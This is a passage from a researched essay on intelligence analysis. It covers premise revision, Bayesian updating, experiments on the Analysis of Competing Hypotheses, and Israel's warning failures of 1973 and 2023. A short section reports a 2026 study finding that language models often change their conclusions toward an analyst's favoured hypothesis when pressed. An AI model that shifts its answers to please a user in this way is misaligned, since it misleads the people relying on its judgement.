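Practice with a single system seems to help only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 sequences each with the settings held constant, and told them after each sequence when the switch had happened. System neglect shrank modestly, mostly where the urns were very different, and the students earned about 15% less than someone using Bayes' rule would have. Intelligence analysts rarely get close to 20 prompt, unambiguous answers to the same kind of question. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) found a similar pattern among people setting prices before a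 possible change.

People seem to do better on other tasks. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked quantities that changed often, and their estimates correlated with the best possible ones at 0.96 for magnitudes and 0.80 for probabilities. This shows that they adjusted their estimates in the right direction at the right time. It does not rule out system neglect, because estimates can correlate closely with the best possible ones and still be consistently too extreme or too cautious.

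People can also learn to treat outliers and lasting changes differently when they know which to expect. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), participants placed a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon occasionally turned to a new target and stayed there. In the other, its aim drifted slowly and an occasional shot landed at random. Participants correctly moved the shield a long way after a surprising shot in the first condition and largely ignored such shots in the second.

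The P300, an electrical brain response to surprise, rose after both kinds of event. A larger response went with more learning when changes lasted and less when they did not. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found the same reversal in how much people's pupils widened during a colour-prediction task. An analyst therefore cannot judge whether to revise a premise just from feeling surprised. The right response depends on whether surprises in that situation tend to reflect lasting changes. The experimenters explained this to the participants, but analysts have to work it out for themselves.

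### When to act

Waiting for another month of data can do serious harm if the alternative to the current premise is dangerous. Suppose missing a campaign of pressure would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the probability of a campaign is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from acting, measured in false alarms. These are equal when *p* is 1/21, so the government's neighbour should act once the probability rises above about 5%.

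In the run of seven, nine and eight incidents, the first month raises the probability of a campaign from 2% to 4.6%, just short of that threshold, and the second raises it to 31%. The neighbour should then start to prepare, even though its analysts still think, correctly, that the premise is probably true.

An analyst who reports a 31% chance as "likely" because a miss would be so damaging has already allowed for that damage, and a minister who then applies the 5% threshold will count it twice. The minister should judge how bad each error would be, because the minister knows what else the money and ships could do. People may not weigh the consequences of errors at all. Massey and Wu cite an earlier experiment on detecting changes in which people behaved largely the same when the payoffs varied.

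The threshold also depends on what the action would achieve. If preparing would prevent only half the damage, its benefit is 10 times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 9%. If repeated false alarms would lead crews to ignore the next one, each does more harm than it first appears to, and the threshold should be higher still. A small step, such as an extra reconnaissance flight, is justified at a much lower probability. If missing the campaign would do 100 times as much harm as a wasted flight, and the flight would reveal the campaign in time, the flight is worth making at a probability of 1%.

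## Structured techniques for testing premises, and whether they work

Few intelligence analysts calculate likelihood ratios. Their agencies mostly teach structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for laying out an argument and looking for its weak points. A 2004 US law made these techniques part of intelligence work. The CIA's public manual, *A Tradecraft Primer*, presents them as a way to deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind.

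### Four techniques for exposing a premise

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their current judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including beliefs so obvious that nobody has stated them. For each one, they ask why they believe it, how sure they are, what could make it false, and what would happen to the judgement if it were false. The judgement that the six ships are on exercise assumes that the government wants to avoid war and that it controls its navy.

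An assumptions check is meant to stop analysts from treating a premise as certain. Once an analyst has written "90% sure, because this government has always backed down", later evidence can lower the figure. Under such a check, the 1962 Cuba estimate would have had to state the untested assumption that Moscow understood how Americans would react. But people can list only the assumptions they notice, and listing them does not stop people from interpreting the next report as they would have before.

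Indicators address that problem of interpreting evidence. An indicator is an observable event, named in advance, that would count for or against a premise. Analysts who have already decided what an event would mean will find it harder to explain away. A good indicator is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. In an earlier example, a government willing to fight had a 30% chance of requisitioning car ferries and a cautious one had a 2% chance, which is a likelihood ratio of 15. If the ferries stay in service, that is weak evidence against willingness to fight, and it lowers a 10% probability to about 7%.

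An indicator must also appear early enough to be useful. A crackdown by the Shah would have been a poor indicator in 1978, because he might have ordered it only when his government was already close to collapse. Some AI researchers now draw up similar lists of indicators for dangerous capabilities.

Devil's advocacy is mainly a remedy for organisations where everyone agrees. One person or team builds the best possible case against the accepted view. They pick the assumption that looks weakest, recheck the evidence for gaps, doubtful sources and signs of deception, and present a rival explanation. Israeli military intelligence has a permanent unit for this. Its weakness as a method is that colleagues know the advocate would have argued the other side whatever the facts. The objection itself is therefore not evidence against the premise, and only the facts the advocate finds should change anyone's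 mind.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its estimate has already failed. The members suppose that three months have passed and troops have landed on the island, and each separately writes down how that happened. This helps them think of hypotheses missing from their list and gives them a possible replacement for the premise. One member might write that a general acted without orders, in which case the government could be as cautious as everyone thought and the forecast would still be wrong. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, so the team should use the stories to find new hypotheses and judge their probabilities separately.

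Experiments on structured techniques have concentrated on a more elaborate one, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

### How ACH works

Heuer designed ACH to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. It has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each report. Work along the rows, rating each report as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
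4. Remove the reports that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistencies, and favour the hypothesis with the fewest.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few reports that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name indicators that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Suppose an analyst has three hypotheses for why the ships are gathering: an exercise, a bluff to frighten the neighbour, or a landing. The table shows the analyst's ratings for four reports. The percentages, which ACH does not require, are the chances of each report turning up if the hypothesis is true. The analyst rates a report as inconsistent with a hypothesis if that chance is 20% or less.

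| Report | Exercise | Bluff | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six landing ships are in port | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| A field hospital appears at the port | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (40%) | Consistent (80%) |
| The navy invites foreign officers aboard | Consistent (50%) | Consistent (50%) | Inconsistent (20%) |
| The navy cancels shore leave | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (40%) | Consistent (80%) |
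| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The ships are equally likely to be there under all three hypotheses, so the report is useless for choosing between them, even if it is the most alarming item in the file. An analyst following ACH would rightly remove this row. An analyst who had looked only at the "exercise" column might have counted the report as support for that hypothesis.

### Where ACH departs from Bayes' rule

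The bluff ranks first under ACH because it has no inconsistencies. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the reports are independent, Bayes' rule gives the exercise 9%, the bluff 35% and the landing 56%. The hospital and the cancelled leave are each twice as likely under a landing as under a bluff. That difference doesn't affect the ACH ranking, because both reports are rated "consistent" with both hypotheses and ACH counts only inconsistencies.

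ACH also does not use prior probabilities. If the analyst had started with 80% for an exercise and 10% for each alternative, the final probabilities would have been 43% for the exercise, 35% for the landing and 22% for the bluff. ACH gives the reverse order.

The counting rule is based on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis in intelligence so conclusively. One exercise in five might include a field hospital, so the hospital tents make an exercise less likely without ruling it out.

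Many versions of ACH let analysts score a strong inconsistency as −2 and a weaker one as −1, without a clear line between the two. Suppose two analysts are choosing between two explanations, an exercise and a landing. They agree that five reports count mildly against an exercise and that three count somewhat more strongly against a landing. Both give the exercise −5. If the first analyst scores the three stronger reports at −2 each, the landing gets −6 and that analyst favors the exercise. If the second saves −2 for extreme cases, the landing gets only −3 and that analyst favors the landing.

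Counting also encourages people to treat related reports as separate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The users did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

The most serious weakness for premise revision is in step 4, where analysts remove evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. Suppose the navy loads hundreds of children's life jackets. That would be strange before an exercise, a bluff or a landing, so the report is inconsistent with all three hypotheses and an analyst following the rule would remove it. Yet it is the best clue that the list of hypotheses is incomplete and that the navy may be planning to evacuate families from the island. Heuer also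 tells analysts to reconsider their hypotheses at this stage, but the scores give them no reason to.

Agencies do not all use the same procedure. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to the CIA's manual, and it repeats a technique from that manual only where DIA uses or interprets it slightly differently. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, a British defence handbook departs further from Heuer. It tells analysts to score how likely each report would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. Analysts who do this are considering the right question, and they give credit for supporting evidence. But Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods, so one report that is nearly impossible under a hypothesis can make that hypothesis very unlikely, while under the British method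 the hypothesis loses only a few points.

### Experiments on ACH

The CIA manual describes ACH as highly effective when there is a lot of information, but cites no evidence for this. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, ran an early test. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004; published in a journal in 2008), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees of a large research company why a gun turret had exploded on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989.

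Nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion. The participants chose between three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round divided 100 points among the explanations. Half of them used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

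The researchers tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence for what one already believes. They measured the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

ACH seemed to help only the people who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Among those 12 people, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the 12 who had worked as analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The apparent benefit may not be real, because the comparisons involve groups of five and seven people and the statistical test treated repeated answers from the same person as independent.

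Participants recognised contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. They read a piece of evidence as pointing the opposite way from what was intended in only 14 of 984 ratings. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment with US Army analysts that found much the same. Pairs of analysts predicted which route an enemy would take, then received reports that supported the two most likely routes equally. Their confidence in their first choice tended to rise, and they often treated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception.

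Dhami and colleagues tested 50 British analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, on a problem with a calculable answer. A captive belongs to one of four tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a region's people. The analysts could see how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which traits the captive had. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the captive is from the tribe with 30% of the people, and a 31% chance that he is from the largest tribe. Half of the analysts took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the rest could work as they liked.

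Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the right tribe, or 36%, compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer, or 33%. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The written work shows how the two groups reached their answers:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative each trait was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
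| Tested whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Only five of the ACH analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nineteen also counted supporting evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. ACH helped analysts recognise informative evidence, but this did not lead to better answers. The ACH analysts' ratings of how useful each trait was had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

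The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Simple arithmetic did more than ACH to improve the estimates. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the figures of just three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging.

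The fall in error is less impressive when compared with simple guesses. Giving every tribe 25% would have been off by an average of 13.5 points, and using each tribe's share of the population would have been off by 9.5, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 analysts. Still, averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, and averaging random numbers did not.

Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence agencies, using a scenario based on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the reports. But the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The possibility of deception had the largest influence on how much participants believed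 a report.

Real sources seldom come with exact error rates, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants with NATO-style ratings. Participants first stated what probability each rating meant to them, so the researchers could calculate the answers those figures implied.

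ACH users came no closer to those answers than other people did. Both groups moved too little, as in Edwards's experiments. Their answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, when their own figures implied 33. Some cases were mirror images, with the same evidence pointing to the opposite conclusion. ACH users' answers to these differed by an average of 22 points, compared with 18 in the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance.

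ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant no more reliable than a coin toss should have counted for nothing, but they gave it about 30% of the weight of a claim from a perfect informant. At that rate, three or four useless informants could cancel out one who is always right. Only the ACH group rated individual pieces of evidence, so people who don't use ACH may make the same mistake.

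A review of six experiments on ACH concluded that it has little or no overall benefit for judgement and may do harm. The reviewers, one of whom had helped run several of the experiments, advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Their evidence of harm is weaker than their evidence that ACH has little benefit, because most of the differences in accuracy and consistency that favoured people who did not use ACH were small or could have been due to chance.

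### How much confirmation bias analysts show

Several of these experiments suggest that analysts are less prone to confirmation bias than advocates of ACH assume. In the battleship study, the correlation between existing beliefs and later ratings was 0.23 for people with experience as analysts and 0.47 for the others. Dhami and colleagues could classify the methods of 20 British analysts without ACH training. Of these, 16 weighed evidence on both sides and 4 counted only the supporting evidence. In a separate experiment, 191 law students investigated a suspect. With or without ACH, they chose more questions that could clear the suspect than ones that could incriminate the suspect.

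In another experiment, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked on problems in which different ways of counting the evidence led to different answers. About 66% weighed both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed in two further problems, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with a third of those who relied on contrary evidence. That last group had only nine people, but the result doesn't support ACH's counting rule.

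In a companion experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university did worse, and 57% chose the answer that supporting evidence alone would favour. They made this choice less often when the table had a row for each hypothesis and a column for each piece of evidence. ACH's own layout, which swaps the rows and columns, showed no clear advantage over plain text.

These results do not show that analysts would avoid the errors made over Cuba and Iran. The Dutch participants received every piece of evidence already labelled as consistent or inconsistent, so they had no ambiguous reports to interpret in light of their beliefs. The British analysts had no stake in which tribe the captive came from and had not spent years defending a view about it. The Army experiment was closer to real work because its analysts committed to a forecast before the contrary reports arrived, and they did show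 the bias.

### What defenders of ACH say

Supporters of ACH can object that the tests are short and artificial. In the tribe problem, analysts had all the relevant evidence on paper, and a truth serum had made the captive honest. Real analysts may have hundreds of reports, some of them false, and no complete list of hypotheses. The researchers reply that if ACH does not help with an easy problem, they see no reason it should help with a hard one. But a table might help little with 12 facts on one page and a lot with 300 in a filing system. The battleship study partly answers this objection, because experienced analysts showed no clear benefit even with 60 pieces of evidence. But it took two hours at most, and a real crisis can last for months.

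More training might also help, since few of the British analysts followed the method exactly. But stricter training in the official rule could make their answers worse, because many of them departed from it by counting supporting evidence, which is an improvement.

Another defence of ACH is that it documents an analyst's reasoning. *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends it for controversial questions that need a clear record. A table shows colleagues which reports a judgement depends on, and shows later investigators what the analyst thought before anyone knew the outcome. Tests of accuracy do not measure these benefits. But the record is useful only if it reflects the analyst's real reasoning, and 9 of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own tables. Analysts could also record their reasoning as probabilities and likelihoods, as the six CIA analysts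 did during the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969.

Heuer thought that ACH would also help groups by showing exactly where their members disagree. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence on this. In one small experiment, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and all of them showed confirmation bias. No group worked without it, so the experiment cannot show whether ACH helped.

### Finding a hypothesis that nobody listed

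Most of these experiments gave participants the hypotheses at the start. The battleship study had three, the tribe problem four and the graffiti cases two. Such tests measure updating, or how people divide their belief among known possibilities. They provide little evidence about premise revision, in which analysts must notice that their list of hypotheses depends on a false belief. In the tribe problem, 48 of the 50 analysts identified every hypothesis, but they only had to copy the names from the page.

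Researchers could test how well analysts revise their premises by giving them a plausible but false premise, followed by reports that contradict it, and measuring how long they take to think of the true explanation. Other analysts should get cases in which the premise is true and the contrary reports are wrong. Otherwise a technique that made analysts doubt everything would appear to work.

The closest recent test used language models instead of analysts. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 988 cases from sources such as accident investigations, reports of computer failures and scientific papers. The researchers removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models first answered directly, and then with a choice of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings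 were close to those of human experts.

The techniques had no consistent effect. They raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by almost 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Whether a model gained had little to do with how good it was to begin with. Zhong and colleagues found that the techniques sometimes narrowed the range of candidate hypotheses, whereas someone with a false premise needs a wider range. The ratings reflect how well the hypotheses fitted the facts and how useful they looked, not whether they were true. The models could choose their own techniques, so the test does not isolate the effect of ACH.

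Analysts can also use AI to compare hypotheses they already have. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an analyst writes two competing five-year forecasts and checks both against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with worked examples and expert comments, which cannot show whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

A model's answers may also lean too far towards the analyst's view. Of the 14 models tested in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions often changed it most easily when pressed towards a particular answer. An analyst who mentions a favourite hypothesis while asking a model to fill in an ACH table may therefore get a table that supports that hypothesis. Edwards hid his current estimate from the people who judged his evidence, and analysts could hide theirs from a model. They could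 also ask it separately what else might explain the reports that fit none of their hypotheses.

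## Why organisations keep a premise: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, as did Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, on 7 October 2023. Before each attack, some Israeli intelligence officers doubted the premise that led their colleagues to expect quiet, but their organisation kept it.

### How a doubted premise survives

Suppose the office that covers the island dispute has told ministers for six years that the government is cautious. An analyst can repeat that judgement without anyone's permission, but to withdraw it he or she has to persuade the section head who wrote last year's estimate, and then the director who defended it to the cabinet. Other departments have built plans and budgets on the judgement.

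Passing reports up through managers can distort the evidence even if nobody hides anything on purpose. Suppose the chance of an enemy landing starts at 10%. Eight independent reports then point to a landing, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and eight equally strong ones point to an exercise. They cancel out, so the chance should stay at 10%. But if the office believes it is an exercise, and three levels of managers each drop half of the landing reports they receive and pass on all the others, the minister sees one warning and eight reassurances. A minister who took those reports at face value would put the chance of a landing at about 0.1%.

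Officers also change jobs every few years. A newcomer may read the latest report without knowing about the earlier ones, and so see one odd report instead of a development that took years. If an office has already raised a false alarm, fewer people may listen to its next warning, or it may hesitate to give one.

As with Cuba and Iran, most of the evidence for these effects comes from studies of failures.

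### The Conception, 1973

The premise of 1973, which Israelis call the Conception, was that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

Military Intelligence, the army directorate that produces Israel's main national estimate, had good sources for this view. The view described Egyptian thinking fairly well until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts therefore kept their view for about a year after it stopped being true.

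In the last two weeks before the war, they explained each anomaly separately:

| Anomaly | How Military Intelligence explained it |
|---|---|
| Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the canal | It was holding its autumn exercise |
| Syria moved tanks and artillery up to the Golan Heights | It feared an Israeli attack, having lost about a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
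| King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
| The Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October | Moscow might fear an Israeli attack, or might have quarrelled with its allies |

Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, also mentioned a third possible reason for the Soviet departure, that Moscow knew its allies were about to attack, but he still thought war unlikely. On 5 October his directorate acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive but rated the probability of war as low because it saw no sign that Egypt had changed its view of the balance of forces.

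The departure of the Soviet families should have changed the estimate most. Moscow had no reason to send aircraft for women and children at short notice because of a yearly exercise. Analysts therefore needed a separate explanation for the departure, which should have lowered the probability they gave the Conception.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the 1973 failure, told Ynet that many people inside Military Intelligence warned of the danger and that Zeira ignored them. Some warnings never reached Zeira. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the army's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the papers on.

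Zeira's standing came partly from a false alarm. In the spring of 1973 the army prepared for an Egyptian attack, at considerable cost, while Zeira said that war was unlikely. When no attack came, he looked like a better judge than the generals who had worried. But this was weak evidence of good judgement, because a forecast of no war would be right in most months.

Israel's leaders held urgent discussions in the final day before the war. During the night, a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. The army began to call up most of its reserves only that morning, a few hours before the attack.

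### The reforms and the devil's advocate unit

Golda Meir's government set up a state commission of inquiry less than a month after the fighting subsided, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7, conspiracy theories fill*. Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, led it. The reforms that followed were meant to give the government more than one source of estimates.

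Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes the system that resulted. The army's regional commands now write analyses that compete with those of Military Intelligence. The Mossad, the foreign ministry and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, gained research departments. Military Intelligence also has a devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite is likely".

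The unit's officers write papers arguing against the directorate's assessments and examine sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment does not expect. Their memos go directly to the director's office and to all the main decision-makers, so a section head cannot stop them. Any other analyst may write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions.

Kuperwasser, who ran the research division until 2006, thought these arrangements worked, and wrote that analysts respected the unit's staff. But he noted that analysts seldom wrote "different opinion" memos, and suggested that the official estimate might already include their views. They may also have feared for their careers, although Kuperwasser wrote that senior officers did not criticise those who wrote such memos.

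The competition was also limited because only Military Intelligence had the means to put together a complete picture. The other departments could question its estimate but could hardly replace it. The Agranat Commission had also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, but the agencies resisted, and prime ministers did not want anyone between them and the agency heads. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds that after later failures, too, institutions resisted structural change and politicians did not insist on it.

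### Jericho Wall, 2016–2022

Half a century later, Israel had much better evidence of what its enemy was planning. Over about six years, Israeli intelligence received several versions of a Hamas plan, which the army calls Jericho Wall, to overrun the bases and villages around Gaza.

Roni Numa, a retired general, leads the army team investigating how officers handled the "Jericho Wall" document. According to the preliminary findings in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, the first reports arrived in 2016 and 2017 and described a plan to break through the defences of the Gaza Division, which guards the border.

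In April 2018 the research division of Military Intelligence sent a paper on the plan to the offices of the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff, among others. In the subtitle, the analysts asked whether Hamas's military wing was building up for a broad attack deep inside Israel. Newsit's *Iσραηλινά ΜΜΕ κατά Νετανιάχου*, a Greek summary of Ynet's reporting, quotes parts of the paper. The analysts called the plan's scope and complexity exceptional. They thought Hamas had a basic ability to carry out several raids at once but was unlikely to do so at that time. They wrote that the plan reflected what Hamas aspired to in the future.

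This was a sensible reading in 2018, but it relied partly on what Hamas could do, which was likely to change. The army issued planning guidelines that year but started no major work on a defence. An updated version of the plan followed in 2019.

The detailed version of Hamas's attack plan came in the spring of 2022. It ran to 40 pages, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*. The plan was for rockets to open the attack, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and gunmen to cross by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. All of this happened on 7 October 2023. The Gaza Division's intelligence staff had circulated an analysis of the plan, with maps and drawings, in May 2022, but interest gradually faded.

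### From a plan to an aspiration

The premise in those years was that Hamas was deterred, and that it wanted quiet so it could govern Gaza and would not risk a large war. Analysts had evidence for this, since Hamas had stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, most recently in May 2023.

Anyone who accepted the premise that Hamas was deterred had to explain why it would write such a plan and practise parts of it. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan read it as a guide to building up forces. On this reading, it showed what Hamas wanted to be able to do one day but was little evidence of what it would do soon. The officers had kept the premise by changing a secondary assumption about what the document was for.

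Armies do write plans they never use, and Raad Saad, who drew this one up, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy much of Gaza and bring Hamas down. But the officers' explanation was very hard to test. An organisation will buy equipment, hold exercises and improve its plans whether it is building up for the distant future or means to attack in the autumn. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, so officers could watch Hamas's preparations for years without having to change their minds.

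In 2018 analysts had doubted that Hamas could carry out the whole plan, and this part of the argument could be tested. A panel under Sami Turgeman, another retired general, later identified changes that Hamas made in the year before the attack. Hamas had reorganised its artillery so it could fire heavy barrages and send explosive drones at observation posts, and it had improved its means of breaching the barrier. Those changes removed much of the reason for doubt, but the army did not fully follow them up.

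The army's own documents also described a smaller attack than the plan did. A Southern Command paper from November 2022 gave one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". The command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In the actual attack, about 5,000 came, according to Benson (2026), in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*.

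### What senior officers did not know

Loss of institutional memory seems to have mattered a great deal. Numa's team found that the heads of Southern Command, Military Intelligence and the Operations Directorate saw the 2022 document but did not know about the earlier versions. They therefore discussed it as new, when it was an advanced stage of a plan that Hamas had been developing for years.

A single ambitious document may be one officer's wishful thinking, but an organisation that returns to the same plan several times, and makes it more practical each time, has shown that it is willing to put effort into it. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops had its commanders known this history. This is a guess made in hindsight, but a plausible one.

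Others did not know about the plan. Herzi Halevi, who had headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command before becoming chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of Jericho Wall near the end of October, after the war had begun. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody briefed Shlomi Binder, who ran the Operations Division, on it either.

### The dissenters of 2023

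The most specific warnings came from V., a warrant officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. She had translated the plan into Hebrew. In July 2023 she told colleagues about an exercise on 25 May in which two companies of Hamas's commando force rehearsed taking over a kibbutz and a military college while senior commanders watched. The fighters shouted to one another the verse that opened the plan. Ynet's *3 שנים אחרי, הנגדת ו' סוף-סוף קיבלה הכרה מצה"ל* quotes her message.

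The verse was better evidence than the exercise alone. A force training for general readiness might well practise seizing a village, but would have little reason to open with those words unless it was rehearsing that plan. The verse still did not show whether or when Hamas would act. A lieutenant colonel answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me," according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

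On 26 September the Gaza Division held a discussion about how it would get warning of a raid. V.'s pressure had helped bring it about, but nobody invited her. Beforehand she sent a list of 19 exercises and pointed out that analysts had fully studied only four, and that about 90% of the material had received no more than a first hearing. She and her commander wrote that Hamas was now practising an operational plan, and that existing sources might not give warning in time to stop it. Other intelligence officers in the division saw the same exercises as routine training for the long term, and their view prevailed.

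The devil's advocate unit also challenged the premise directly, as it was meant to. Its head sent papers to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made the same case in two meetings that month, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

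He seems to have drawn on politics to explain why Hamas would attack now, while V. drew on intercepted exercises to show how. The two arguments were stronger together than either was alone, but published accounts do not suggest that anyone combined them. Readers of the unit's papers also knew that its job was to disagree, which made its papers easier to discount.

The army created extra "red teams" in those weeks to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. They were due to deliver further conclusions in November.

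### False alarms on the last night

The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas commandos had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done this before, and each time it had been an exercise. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that officers assumed this was another exercise, although they saw far more cards over a wider area than before.

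A warning sign should count for less if it has produced false alarms before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and that the cards always come on before an attack. If they also come on during one ordinary night in 100, seeing them raises the chance to about 1%. If they come on during one ordinary night in 20, it rises to only 0.2%. So it was reasonable to think an exercise was more likely than an attack.

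But those figures apply to an ordinary activation. If exercises produced an activation this large only once in 1,000 nights, the chance of an attack would be about 9%. Officers who said "we have seen this before" were using the record of small activations to judge a large one. Even a 1% chance may justify waking the troops on the border.

The officers also weighed the warnings against "reassuring signs", according to Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments*. Such signs can mislead when collection is thin, because silence on an unmonitored channel is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200 had concentrated for years on Hamas's senior leaders and did not follow lower-ranking commanders.

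Discounting a sign because of its record is different from the "cry wolf" effect, in which people react less to an alarm than its record justifies. The evidence for that effect is mixed and comes mostly from fields other than intelligence. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto, who surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, reported in 2019 that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. We can infer little from either study about officers whose job is to assess alarms.

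Some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Material that the army captured in Gaza indicated that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. An alarm at either time would have looked mistaken once the holiday passed without an attack.

### What the army's inquiries found

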